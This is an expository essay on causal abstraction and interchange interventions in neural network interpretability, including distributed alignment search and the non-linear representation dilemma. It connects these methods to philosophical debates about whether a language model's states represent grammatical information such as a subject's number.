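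The proof covers only states that some input produces, so an alignment that is perfect for every input can fail once someone forces the network into a state it never enters by itself. For instance, no input puts h₁ and h₂ both at 3, so the alignment map has no entry for that state. Suppose we extend the map by reading any two equal numbers as "alike". If we then set both units to 3 while the faces are alike, u is 6 and v is 0, so y is 0.06 and the network answers no, whereas the circuit answers yes when both pairs are alike.

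### Grouping units and recoding them

To simplify this network to the circuit, we drop the second-layer units, merge h₁ and h₂ into a single variable (and likewise h₃ and h₄), and merge the values (1, 0) and (0, 1) into "unlike". Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment of this kind breaks down into dropping variables, merging variables and merging values. They call a model a constructive abstraction if it results from such an alignment and satisfies the matching condition.

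Merging values discards information, but it can make a causal explanation better. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, about a bird trained to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, saying that it did so because the target was crimson is misleading, since the bird would have pecked at a scarlet one too. Similarly, the network's answer depends on whether the two shapes differ, not on which one is the square.

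Grouping is often not enough for a network that has learned its own weights, because several variables may share the same units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that computes "and": it returns true if both of its inputs are 1. Its hidden units are

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

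and it returns true if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above 0. It is right on all four inputs. The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden layer is the input turned through that angle.

Suppose we align h₁ with the variable for the first input. The base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Taking the first input's value from the source makes both values 1, so the result should be true. But with h₁ from the source (0.60) and h₂ from the base (0.94), the total is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, and the network returns false. No input produces this combination of h₁ and h₂.

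The variables are nevertheless there. If we rotate (h₁, h₂) back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates y₁ and y₂ equal the first and second inputs. The base has coordinates (0, 1). Replacing y₁ with the source's value gives (1, 1), and rotating forward again gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. The total is then 0.08, so the network returns true, as it should.

Before the rotation, no grouping of the units would have let us find the variables. The rotation leaves the network unchanged and only describes its state in different coordinates, as we might describe a position in a city by its tilted street grid instead of by north and east. But the intervention differs, because replacing y₁ changes h₁ and h₂ together, by amounts that depend on both.

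In general, a recoding is a one-to-one function from the network's states to new coordinates, so we can convert back after changing a coordinate. Geiger and colleagues also require the new coordinates to behave like separate parts. Interventions on different coordinates must have the same joint effect in either order, and an intervention on a coordinate must cancel any earlier intervention on the same one. An alignment map may first recode the state and then group the new coordinates into variables.

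### Learning the rotation

In a real network nobody knows the right angle in advance, and a layer may have hundreds of dimensions. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger and colleagues introduce in *Finding Alignments*, learns the rotation from examples. The researcher chooses a layer, writes down a simpler model and decides how many of the rotated coordinates to give each of its variables. For each example the procedure then has four steps:

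1. Pick a base and a source at random, and run the simpler model with the interchange intervention to find the output it predicts.
2. Run the network on both inputs and rotate both activations at the chosen layer.
3. Replace the variable's coordinates in the base with those from the source, rotate back and let the network finish.
4. Compare the network's output with the prediction, and adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the difference.

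If R is the rotation, P₁ keeps only the variable's coordinates and P₀ keeps only the others, the activation in the third step is

h_new = R⁻¹(P₀ R h_base + P₁ R h_source).

The network's weights stay fixed throughout. In the original method, researchers choose the number of coordinates by trial and error, while a later version, described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns it along with the rotation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives a more general description, in which any learnable one-to-one function can replace the rotation, and the leftover coordinates hold activity that makes no difference to behaviour.

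The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the simpler model predicts. The Stanford AI Lab explains it with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose we guess that it adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. On the input 1, 3, 5, the simpler model gets a first sum of 4 and a total of 9. On 4, 5, 6, it gets a first sum of 9 and a total of 15. If we replace the first sum in the first run with the one from the second, the simpler model should return 9 + 5 = 14. The swap counts as a success if the network also returns 14 when we replace the state that supposedly holds its first sum with the corresponding state from the second run.

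A network can be right on every input and still score below 1. The "and" network does so without the rotation, when swaps of h₁ succeed in only 15 of the 16 combinations of base and source. With the rotation, all 16 succeed. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a score of 1 for every variable indicates that all possible interventions have the same effect in both models. However, researchers studying a large network can try only a sample of the possible swaps, and the score compares only final outputs.

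Geiger and colleagues tested their method on a network that had learned the same-or-different task by training. Each object was a random list of four numbers, and the trained network also handled objects it had not met before. They compared three simpler models, all of which solve the task. One computes both comparisons, another computes only the comparison of the first pair as a separate step, and the last merely stores the first object until the final step. Because the answer is always yes or no, guessing gives about 0.50. With 16 units in each layer and eight coordinates for the intervention, the best scores from three attempts were:

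| Simpler model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| First comparison only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| First object only | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

A search through groups of unrotated units reached only 0.60 in the first layer for the model with both comparisons. A version of the learned alignment forced to line up with individual units reached 0.73. So the network does have the structure of the circuit, but spread across shared units. Both models that contain the first comparison can score high without contradiction, because dropping a variable from the model with two comparisons gives the model with one.

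The researchers then tested whether the state for "the first pair is alike" recorded the objects themselves, from which a later layer could work out the comparison. They searched for a second rotation that would split the state and isolate the identity of the first object. Scores stayed at about 0.51, so the state seems to record whether the objects are alike but not which objects they are.

Geiger and colleagues got a different result with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It had been trained to decide, for pairs of sentences that differ in one word, whether the first makes the second true, as *A man is talking to someone in a taxi* does for *A man is talking to someone in a car*. Their simpler model had a variable for whether the first word implies the second, as *taxi* implies *car*. The alignment scored a perfect 1.00 in the ninth of twelve layers. But this time a second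 rotation split the state into two parts, one for each word, with a score of up to 0.98. So the state recorded the two words, although it had seemed to record the relation between them. When we ask what information a network draws on, it will matter whether a grammatical variable stands for a general relation or for a list of the words involved.

Because the search optimises the score, it might find structure where none exists. To test this, the researchers applied the method to untrained networks with random weights, which perform at chance on the task. In small networks, the search could not raise the score above chance. It could when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input, because a large collection of random mechanisms contains some that happen to produce the behaviour being searched for. They concluded that the method cannot build new behaviour out of random structure,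 but this conclusion is safer for networks of ordinary size than for very wide ones.

### Rocks, automata and unrestricted maps

Philosophers met a similar problem long before anyone applied causal abstraction to neural networks. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, which is a device with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. Take an automaton that goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock that warms a little each second in the sun goes through four physical states in four seconds. If we let A stand for "the first or the third physical state" and B for "the second or the fourth", the rock goes through A, B, A, B as well. Matching physical states to a program's states in the same way would let us say that the rock runs a parser.

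In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), David Chalmers replied that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock actually did. A system implements an automaton only if it would also have moved to the right next state had it been in a different one. Chalmers also proposed that the states of a serious computation have several parts, each of which must correspond to its own part of the physical system. The rock has no separate parts for the grammatical number of the subject and that of the latest noun.

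Causal abstraction seems to satisfy both demands, since interventions test what would have happened in other circumstances and the alignment map assigns each variable its own units or coordinates. But the freedom to recode states brings the problem back. Suppose a network that chooses a verb has a layer with two units. Unit s is 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular, and unit q does the same for the most recent noun. The network ignores q and picks *are* if s is above one half.

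The obvious simpler model has a variable for the grammatical number of the subject. A less direct model has a variable Q for the number of the latest noun and a variable P for whether the subject and the latest noun match in number. If they match, the model gives the verb the latest noun's number, and otherwise it gives the verb the opposite number. For *the keys to the cabinet*, the latest noun is singular and does not match the subject, so the verb is plural. This model also always picks the right verb.

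We can now recode the layer by keeping q and replacing s with a new coordinate that is 1 if s and q are equal and 0 otherwise. The recoding is one-to-one, because we can recover s from the new coordinate and q. We then swap P, with *the keys to the cabinet* as the base and *the keys to the cabinets* as the source. The strange model now has a match and a singular latest noun, so it predicts *is*. In the network, the base has s = 1 and q = 0, so the new coordinate is 0. We replace it with the source's 1 and convert back. Now s must equal q, so s is 0, and the network picks *is*. The same agreement holds for every other swap, even though only the recoding compares the two nouns and the network doesn't use the latest one at all.

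Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this can happen almost everywhere. They allow any one-to-one recoding of each layer, and they consider only interventions that insert values arising from actual inputs. Under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task, written as a causal model without loops, is then a causal abstraction of any network for that task:

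1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different states in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some state that would produce it.
4. The network has enough units and layers to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Informally, the second assumption says that every state identifies the input that caused it, so we can work out from the state what value each variable of the algorithm has. The third says that every output has a state that produces it, so for each swap there is some state that yields the output the algorithm predicts. A map with no restrictions can be built, case by case, to lead to that state. Sutter and colleagues describe the result as a kind of extreme overfitting, since constructing the map requires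 perfect information about the network.

The assumptions are mild but not trivial. The researchers show that a transformer with random initial weights almost certainly satisfies the second, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory for models with very large vocabularies, but in practice language models seem able to produce nearly all their outputs.

Unlike Putnam's argument, the theorem does not apply to rocks, because a rock doesn't perform the task. But if a network performs the task correctly and satisfies the other four assumptions, every algorithm for the task is an abstraction of it. Causal conformity was supposed to require more than conformity, because a device's inner structure also had to fit the rules. With unrestricted maps, this requirement adds nothing for such networks, and two grammars that Quine's schoolboys could not have told apart would both fit the inner structure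 of the same network.

The existence of a map doesn't mean anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. They repeated the same-or-different test with a flexible, non-linear recoding in place of the rotation. With rotations, the scores of the two models that contain a comparison fell in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With the non-linear maps, they were almost perfect in every layer, so the method could no longer show where the network makes its comparisons. In untrained networks, the most complex maps scored over 80 per cent. The exception was the model that stores the first object, which stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. The researchers suspect their maps were too small for it, since the hidden states seem to contain the object's identity.

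They also used Pythia, a family of language models available at several sizes and stages of training. The task was to complete a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. After *Juana and Kristi found a mango* and *Kristi gave it to*, the model should continue with *Juana*. The algorithm had a single inner variable for whether the giver was the person named first or second. The trained models with 160 and 410 million weights had learned the task, but those with 31 and 70 million had not. Yet the researchers could align the algorithm to all four. They could also align it perfectly to models with random weights, which had learned nothing, at every size.

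These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network performs the task. The maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but the scores were low when the training and test sentences used different names, so the maps had probably memorised something about particular names. Generalisation to new kinds of input is a natural condition to add to causal abstraction, and it would exclude many bad alignments.

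### Restricting the map

A more common reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. Most research on language models already does this, relying on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode information along directions in the space of their activations. The way networks compute gives the hypothesis some support, because each unit receives a weighted sum of the units in the layer before it. A unit can therefore pick up information that lies along a single direction in one step, whereas information encoded nonlinearly would take several steps to become usable.

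The restriction rules out the strange model of agreement. To see this, try every rotation of the units s and q at once. Let θ be the angle between the s axis and the direction that we assign to P. If we swap the coordinate along this direction, a little trigonometry gives the new value of s:

s_new = cos²θ × s_source + sin²θ × s_base + sinθ cosθ × (q_source − q_base).

In both *the key to the cabinet* and *the key to the cabinets*, s is 0. If the first is the base and the second the source, P is "no match" and the latest noun is singular, so the strange model predicts *are*. If we reverse the roles, P is "match" and the latest noun is plural, so the prediction is again *are*. But s_new is sinθ cosθ in one case and −sinθ cosθ in the other. These cannot both be above one half, so at least one swap gives *is*, whatever the angle. The simple model needs no rotation, since s already serves as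 its only inner variable.

The experiments support the same conclusion, though less clearly. The Pythia model with 410 million weights began to master the giving task around step 3,000 of its training. Sutter and colleagues found that the most complex map they tried on it scored almost perfectly from the start of training, while the linear maps' scores rose roughly in line with the model's own ability. A test that detects something the model has learned should behave as the linear maps did. But the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself, which suggests that they too can supply part of the solution. The earlier experiment that used rotations on very wide random networks raises the same worry.

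Geiger and colleagues worry that building the linear hypothesis into the theory would exclude too much. They cite the "onion" representations that Róbert Csordás and colleagues found in small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. These networks store the items at different scales of magnitude, one inside another, so no rotation can separate them. If we allowed only rotations, we would wrongly conclude that such a network has no variable for, say, the second item. Geiger and colleagues would rather leave the choice of recoding open and treat each proposal as an empirical hypothesis about the network.

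Leaving the choice open requires some way to weigh a map's score against its complexity, and nobody has a principled one. An earlier debate about probes ran into the same difficulty. A probe is a small program that learns to read a variable, such as the number of a noun, from a network's activations. A powerful probe may work out the variable itself, while a weak one may miss information that the network has. Researchers proposed remedies, including a check on how much a probe can memorise, but never settled the question. The problem remains when researchers intervene on activations instead of only reading them, though many hoped it wouldn't. The theorem shows that a powerful alignment map, like a powerful probe, can work out the variable itself.

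Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case which maps to allow. Where there is reason to think a network encodes a feature linearly, researchers may restrict the map to linear functions. Otherwise they have to balance accuracy against complexity. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to read the Pythia results as support for linear encoding, but they say they cannot justify this formally. A claim that a grammar is a causal abstraction of a language model is therefore incomplete until it specifies which maps the researchers allowed. The reasons for allowing only those maps have to come from outside the definition of causal abstraction.

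## From causal abstraction to information drawn on

Suppose researchers have justified their choice of maps and found that the agreement rule, written as a causal model, is a causal abstraction of a language model. This does not yet answer Peacocke's question. A causal abstraction matches one pattern of causes and effects with another, whereas Peacocke wants to know what information produces the verb. An argument from the match to the information needs four steps:

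1. A causal model built from the grammar is a causal abstraction of the network.
2. The network's inputs and outputs have linguistic content.
3. An inner state that has the causal place of one of the model's variables takes on the content of that variable.
4. If states with those contents cause a system's outputs, the system draws on the grammar's information.

In the agreement model, S stands for the number of the subject and V for the form of the verb. For *the keys to the cabinet*, the argument would therefore conclude that the network produces *are* because one of its states has the content "the subject is plural" and because the network has the information that verbs agree with their subjects. The steps support the claim about this subject much better than the claim about verbs in general.

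### Carrying out an algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use causal abstraction to explain what it takes for a brain or a network to carry out a particular computation. Their principle, "no computation without abstraction", is that a system carries out a computation only if the computation, written as a causal model, is an abstraction of the system, if necessary after a one-to-one recoding. They leave room for further conditions, since the system's states may also need the right content and some recodings may be illegitimate.

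A second device for the shapes-and-faces task illustrates the worry about recodings. Unlike the original circuit, it has a separate step only for comparing the shapes, and it stores the result as D1. It computes the final answer, D2, directly from all four inputs, and its output copies D2. The model doesn't specify how the device computes D2, so it could look up the answer in a list of the sixteen possible cases. No variable records whether the faces are alike.

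We can still recode the device by keeping D1 and replacing D2 with a coordinate that is 1 when D1 and D2 are equal. The faces must be alike if the shapes are alike and the answer is yes, or if the shapes are unlike and the answer is no. So the new coordinate always has the value that the circuit's face comparison should have, and the circuit is an abstraction of the recoded device. But setting the face comparison to "alike" now means replacing the whole mechanism of D2 with one that copies D1. Many people would deny that this device uses the circuit's algorithm, or that a child who solved the task this way would represent whether the faces match.

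Geiger and colleagues understand this reaction but lean towards treating abstraction as sufficient. They accept a view of causal explanation on which a good explanation describes what would have happened if things had been different and identifies something we could manipulate. An abstraction does both, even with an odd recoding, because the recoding gives us a way to set one variable while leaving the others alone. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs it. Geiger and colleagues see a benefit even in this result, because if a suitable recoding always exists, we can always describe control of the network in terms we understand. They concede that the recoding may be too complicated for anyone to use.

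Their reservations concern new cases. Suppose a child passes the test with shapes and faces and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If the child uses the circuit, we should expect the child to pass with shapes and arrows too. If the child fails, the state we took to represent sameness represents, at best, sameness of faces. Geiger and colleagues argue that such predictions are reliable only when the algorithm runs on states the system itself works with. If we recode those states in a way foreign to the system, we have no reason to think that an invented noun, as in *the wugs near the cabinet*, will put the network into the state we have labelled "plural".

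This reservation counts against moving directly from abstraction to Level 1.5. Someone who says that a mechanism draws on the information that a subject is plural expects it to do the same with other plural subjects. An abstraction that holds only for the sentences in a test set does not support that expectation, even if it suffices for carrying out the algorithm on those sentences.

### Words as inputs and outputs

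Geiger and colleagues assume, to simplify their discussion, that the inputs and outputs already have content. For a language model, this assumption raises the old problem of symbol grounding, which is how the symbols in a formal system could mean anything apart from our interpretation of them. Some philosophers explain this meaning by the roles that symbols play within the system. Others think that words can refer to things in the world only through causal links to those things, or through training on tasks that involve them.

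The agreement example doesn't need a full solution to the grounding problem. Harding (2023) points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that the problem is simpler for linguistic properties, because they are properties of the system's own inputs. "The subject is plural" describes a sentence. *The scissors are on the table* has a plural subject even if there is only one pair, so a state could carry the information that the subject is plural without being about scissors. The string *keys* is a plural noun because of how English speakers use it, and a network that processes English text receives that noun whatever happens inside it.

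Outputs are harder, because we need a standard for the right verb. Harding has the researcher stipulate a task, such as choosing the verb form that English requires, and ask what a state represents relative to it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts this for practical work but argues that a general account of representation should avoid such relativity. Peacocke's question is general, and it would be odd if the information a mechanism draws on changed with the experimenter's choice of task. Training does give a language model a task that doesn't depend on the experimenter, which is to predict the next word, and in English text the next word after *the keys to the cabinet* may well be *are*. But developers usually train the model further with other objectives, as Harding notes, so even this standard isn't completely settled.

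### When a state represents the subject's number

The third step gives content to states that are neither inputs nor outputs. Geiger and colleagues rely on a widely shared idea in the philosophy of mind, that an inner state gets its meaning from the causal role it plays in a larger system. To make the idea precise, they use conditions that Harding adapted from philosophers of cognitive science. A state represents a property if it meets three conditions:

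- Information: the state carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible for the state to be wrong about the property.

Harding turned each condition into something that researchers can test on a network. For Information, let Z be the number of the subject and h the activation at some layer after *cabinet*, both varying from sentence to sentence. The information that h carries about Z is

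I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the subject's number before we look at the activation and H(Z | h) is what remains afterwards. The average loss of a probe, meaning the penalty for giving the right answer a low probability, is never smaller than that remaining uncertainty. If half of the sentences have plural subjects, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe with an expected loss of 0.1 bits would then show that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits about number. This is a fact about the whole set of activations. A single vector is informative only given a way of decoding it, just as a raised flag tells us nothing unless we know when people raise it.

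A network can carry information without using it, so Harding tests Use with an intervention. The researcher changes the activation until probes for the subject's number become less certain, while probes for other properties give the same readings as before. If the network uses the information, its choice of verb should get worse in the expected way. An anonymous referee gave Harding the example of a network that continues *the man with the children* with *is* at 99 per cent and *are* at 1 per cent. After the intervention, each should get about 50 per cent. If the network instead put 99 per cent on *was* and 1 per cent on *were*, the change would not be evidence that the network had used number. Likewise, *are* should lose its lead over *is* after *the keys to the cabinet*, but the probability of *fell* should hardly change, since its form is the same for singular and plural subjects.

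The requirement to leave other properties alone is hard to meet because one vector carries information about many things. If the intervention also scrambled the network's record of how the phrases fit together, the network would predict the verb less accurately, and we might attribute this to the subject's number when the lost structure caused it. Harding recommends training probes for possible confounding properties and checking that their readings stay roughly the same.

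Harding tests for Misrepresentation by correcting a state instead of blurring it. Suppose a network continues *the key to the cabinets* with *are*. A state in the network may wrongly encode the subject as plural, or it may correctly encode the subject as singular while *cabinets* affects the verb by some other route. If pushing the state towards "singular" makes the network switch to *is*, the error was in the state. If the state already encodes "singular", we have to look for the cause elsewhere. The test therefore gives some substance to Chomsky's distinction between lacking the rule and misapplying it, since a network could contain the right information and still get the verb wrong.

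The agreement model meets all three conditions if it is an exact abstraction of the network and if the input and output words have linguistic content. The state aligned with S is "plural" when the subject is plural. Swapping it changes the verb. Setting it to "singular" while the network processes *the keys to the cabinet* makes the state wrong and leads to the wrong verb. Geiger and colleagues make the corresponding argument about the circuit's face comparison and conclude that the network's state inherits the content of the variable we align it with.

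Harding's tests still add a restriction on how we may read a state. Nobody knows in advance how later layers decode an activation, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for the decoding and suggests that they be linear and no larger than necessary. Under this restriction, the second device for shapes and faces fails for the content "the two faces are alike", though it would otherwise pass. If all sixteen inputs are equally common, the best linear probe on D1 and D2 always gives "alike" a probability of 50 per cent, since neither variable alone carries any information about the faces. Geiger and colleagues think that variables of the circuit can meet all three conditions even in this device, provided we treat an operation on the device, rather than a set of its states, as bearing the content. But an operation that a researcher could perform is unlikely to be what produces the device's answers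 when nobody is intervening.

The conditions are open to dispute. Harding offers them as building blocks that different theories of representation can use in their own ways, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. *Representation in large language models* rejects the possibility of error as a test of whether something is a representation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. Other theories add a condition about the past. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Jerry Fodor argued that causes alone cannot fix content, because a dog, the light it reflects and the image on the retina all cause the same inner state. Some philosophers reply that content depends on the state's function, which comes from evolution or learning. They then have to decide whether there is content in the states of Swampman, an imaginary duplicate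 of a person that comes into existence by chance and has no history. The philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman's states would at first have no settled content.

The same issue arises for two networks with identical weights, one trained on English and the other produced by chance with a random number generator. Every causal abstraction of one is also a causal abstraction of the other. If content requires a history of learning, only the trained network has a state that means "the subject is plural". The third step then fails as a general principle, but this does not matter in practice because every language model that researchers study has been trained.

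### Switches, lamps and gates

A more basic objection to giving a state content because of its causal place is that nothing in the causal structure makes S a fact about subjects. In a simple circuit, putting one switch up closes a relay, which lights a lamp, and a second switch is unconnected. If we replace "up" with "the first noun is plural", "closed" with "the subject is plural" and "lit" with "*are*", we get the agreement model. The unconnected switch corresponds to N2, the number of the second noun. Without the labels, the grammar and the circuit are the same causal model, so if that model is an abstraction of a language model, a researcher could just as well label its variables as switches and lamps.

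We aren't free to choose the labels for the inputs and outputs, because the network receives and produces words, while the wiring receives finger pressure and produces light. Once N1 stands for the number of a noun and V for the form of a verb, S gets its content from its position between them. The argument therefore depends on its second step, since an abstraction without interpreted inputs and outputs would be a diagram that could be about anything.

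Some philosophers think that content enters even earlier. Fodor's slogan was "no computation without representation", and Michael Rescorla has argued that, in many important cases in cognitive science, a system carries out a computation only if its states have the same content as the states in the computational model. On this view, we cannot first establish that a network carries out a grammatical algorithm and then ask whether its states are about subjects and verbs. Shagrir's *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2020) similarly argues that content helps determine what a physical system computes, because a system can implement several automata at the same time, even in the same physical properties.

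Shagrir, in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, gives a simple case, an electrical gate whose output is high unless both inputs are low:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means true | If low means true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | false or false = false | true and true = true |
| low | high | high | false or true = true | true and false = false |
| high | low | high | true or false = true | false and true = false |
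| high | high | high | true or true = true | false and false = false |

The gate computes "or" under one labelling and "and" under the other. Shagrir imagines it connecting pressure sensors to a robotic arm. In one arrangement the arm moves if either sensor registers pressure, which "or" explains. In another, with the same gate, it moves only if both sensors do, which "and" explains. Shagrir concludes that what the voltages represent, such as pressure on the left side of the gripping surface, determines which function the gate computes.

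The philosopher Frances Egan, whom Shagrir is arguing against, denies this in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*. She argues that the two arrangements differ in the voltages that reach the gate when something presses a sensor, which is an ordinary causal difference. On her view, once we have specified how the gate responds to each voltage and which voltages it receives, we don't need content to determine anything further.

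Whether Shagrir or Egan is right makes little difference for the state aligned with S. Suppose a coordinate in a network takes a low value for plural subjects and a high value for singular ones. We can tell that the low value is the plural one because plural subjects cause it and it causes the network to output *are*. Shagrir would call these facts about the inputs and outputs semantic and Egan would call them causal, but on both views they determine the labels.

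In *the keys to the cabinet*, S could mean "the subject is plural", "the first noun is plural" or "a plural verb comes next", and all three labels fit its place in the model. Other sentences can narrow the choice. In *behind the keys, the cabinet is locked*, the first noun is plural but the subject is singular. In *the keys to the cabinet fell by themselves*, the verb doesn't show number, but the pronoun does. If S tracks the subject's number in the first of these sentences and helps to select *themselves* in the second, it is hard to describe as anything but the subject's number. Geiger and colleagues recommend this method when they ask whether a child's comparison extends from faces to arrows.

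Balcarras shows that the method cannot decide between some grammars, because they differ only on sentences nobody will ever produce. We can invent a "bent" grammar that agrees with the ordinary one about every sentence shorter than 100,000 words and assigns wild interpretations to longer ones. For example, it might make the verb disagree with its subject there. Any account of what knowing a grammar typically causes has to allow exceptions for tiredness and limited memory, so, Balcarras argues, a speaker who meets the conditions for knowing the ordinary grammar also meets them for knowing the bent one. It doesn't help to add that knowing a grammar always produces some further inner state of competence, since we can bend the description of that state to match. Balcarras concludes that either tacit knowledge of a grammar does not fix what a speaker's expressions mean, or it isn't the kind of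 functional state that many philosophers take it to be.

Peacocke's definition gives us some reason to leave the clause about 100,000 words out of an account of the information drawn on. It requires the content to belong to the explanation of the output, and the clause does not help explain any verb that a speaker or a network has ever produced. But this reason depends on what makes a good explanation, because the causal structure itself does not exclude the clause.

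### Egan's gloss

In *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), Egan defends a general position on content, which the *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* explains as three claims. First, no special relation ties a mental state to what it represents. Second, the same kind of state could have had a different content or none. Third, scientists attribute content to a state for practical purposes, to characterise features of the mind that are not themselves about anything.

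On Egan's account, the explanation comes from a computational theory, which specifies the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the algorithm, the structures the algorithm operates on and how neurons realise them. Inputs and outputs have what Egan calls mathematical content, because we map them to the arguments and values of the function. The theory also has an ecological component, made up of facts about the normal environment, including reliable correlations between inner structures and things outside. Those facts explain why computing that function leads to success. If we add that a structure represents an edge, a fly or a plural subject, we are giving what Egan calls a gloss, an informal characterisation.

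For subject-verb agreement, the theory proper would be that a network computes a certain function, that one of its states is high when it processes sentences with plural subjects, and that this state raises the probability of *are*. The ecological component would add that English verbs agree with their subjects, so a network that works this way gets its verbs right in English text. The gloss "this state represents that the subject is plural" lets us sort the network's runs into accurate ones and mistakes. Which gloss we choose depends on our interests. Flies, frog food and small dark moving things all correlate with the same state in a hunting frog. Egan thinks we may say that the state represents flies if we want to explain the frog's place in its environment, frog food if we want to explain its survival, or small dark moving things if we want to explain how its prey-catching mechanism works.

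If this is right, the four-step argument can only end in a gloss, because Peacocke's definition requires content to help explain an output, and on Egan's view it never does. Many philosophers resist this conclusion. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, are uneasy about combining realism about the structures that carry content with pragmatism about the content. They object that neuroscientists identify such structures by looking for signals that correlate with a variable they already take to be the content. Matthen, in *Representationalism Defended*, accepts that mathematical content is a useful notion but denies that the other kind is only a gloss, and Heemskerk, in *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, defends an explanatory role for content. Orlandi (2026), in the review *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, describes Egan's position as an alternative to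 both realism about mental representation and fictionalism, which treats it as a useful fiction.

In distributed alignment search, the researcher writes down a variable for the subject's number and then looks for the state that plays its part. The search uses only the variable's values, so it would find the same rotation if the variable were named "relay closed". This counts against the objection about identifying structures, which seems to apply to neural networks because the researcher chooses the variable first. Replying to a similar objection in the comments on the precis, Egan says that theorists can form and test hypotheses about what a state tracks without first interpreting it, and the search fits that description.

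Egan's position leaves more of Peacocke's question in place than it seems to. Even without the gloss, the theory has to mention plural subjects, because the state correlates with them. It also distinguishes a network in which such a state causes the plural verb from one that only copies the number of the nearest noun. Peacocke and Egan could agree on the result of every experiment on a network and still disagree about whether "because the subject is plural, as the network represents it" belongs in the explanation.

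### This subject and every subject

The fourth step goes from the contents of inner states to the information in the grammar. But a system could represent that a particular subject is plural without having the standing information that English verbs agree with their subjects, and only that rule belongs to the grammar.

*Psychological and Computational Models of Sentence Processing*, a post summarising Pereplyotchik's views, names the two kinds of state. Mental phrase markers represent the structure of the sentence that someone is hearing or reading, and last for milliseconds. Mental syntactic principles represent the general rules of the language. They are standing features of the parsing mechanism and are dormant when the person is neither speaking nor listening.

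The distinction corresponds to the one between a variable and its mechanism. In the agreement model, "the subject is plural" is a value of S, and the agreement rule is the mechanism that sets V. The case for the third step concerns only S. Researchers swap activations without changing the weights, which is where the rule would be if it is anywhere in a trained network.

We cannot apply Harding's Information condition to the rule as it stands, because information requires one thing to vary with another, and neither the rule nor the weights vary from one English sentence to the next. In the formula, H(Z) is 0, so I(Z; h) is 0 whatever the network contains. We could vary the rule by comparing networks trained on English with, for example, networks trained on Swedish, where verbs do not agree with their subjects. We might find that their weights differ systematically. But that would be a fact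 about a population of networks, and the question was what one network draws on.

A successful abstraction matches mechanisms as well as variables. When we switch S, the verb changes as the rule requires, so the verb depends on the subject within the network, which is more than conformity to the rule. But the function from S to V has only two rows, *are* for plural and *is* for singular. A network that satisfies both rows may have a general rule that it also applies to *has* and *have*, *rusts* and *rust*, or it may have a separate arrangement for each verb. To decide between these, we need to find out whether the network uses the same component for all of them.

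Even a general dependence must meet Peacocke's condition. In the compiled Earley parser, the code devoted to a rule was a fair candidate for a state with the rule's content. In a network, the corresponding candidate would be the part of the weights that turns a plural subject into a plural verb. An alignment between activations and variables does not identify that part. The fourth step therefore holds for the information that this subject is plural, but the information in the grammar itself needs a separate argument.

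### Order without content, content without order

Causal abstraction and Level 1.5 also group devices differently. The two machines that judged the distance of a football each divide a constant by a length measured in the pictures. If we can choose the units for that length freely, the same causal model is an abstraction of both machines, although they draw on different information.

The two parsers show the reverse. They draw on the same eight rules, but they pass through different states, so no reasonable map would make a causal model of the Earley parser an abstraction of the CYK parser. Causal abstraction is therefore stricter than Level 1.5 in that it fixes which state causes which and in what order, but looser in that it does not fix what the states are about.

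A grammar does not have an order of steps, so a researcher who writes one as a causal model must supply an order. Here are two ways of doing so for agreement:

- Carry forward: on reaching *keys*, the device records that the subject is plural and passes this record along from word to word until the verb.
- Look back: the device keeps the number of each noun at that noun's own position, and when it needs a verb, it finds the head noun of the subject and retrieves its number.

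Suppose a network looks back to the subject for its number when it predicts the verb, and researchers test whether it carries the number forward from word to word. They replace the activation at *to* in *the keys to the cabinet* with the activation at *to* in *the key to the cabinet*. If the network carried the number forward through that position, it should now continue with *is*. It continues with *are*, because it retrieves the number from *keys*, which the researchers haven't changed. The carry-forward model therefore scores poorly, even though the network uses the subject's number and may use the agreement rule too. The researchers might wrongly conclude from the score that the network doesn't use the number.

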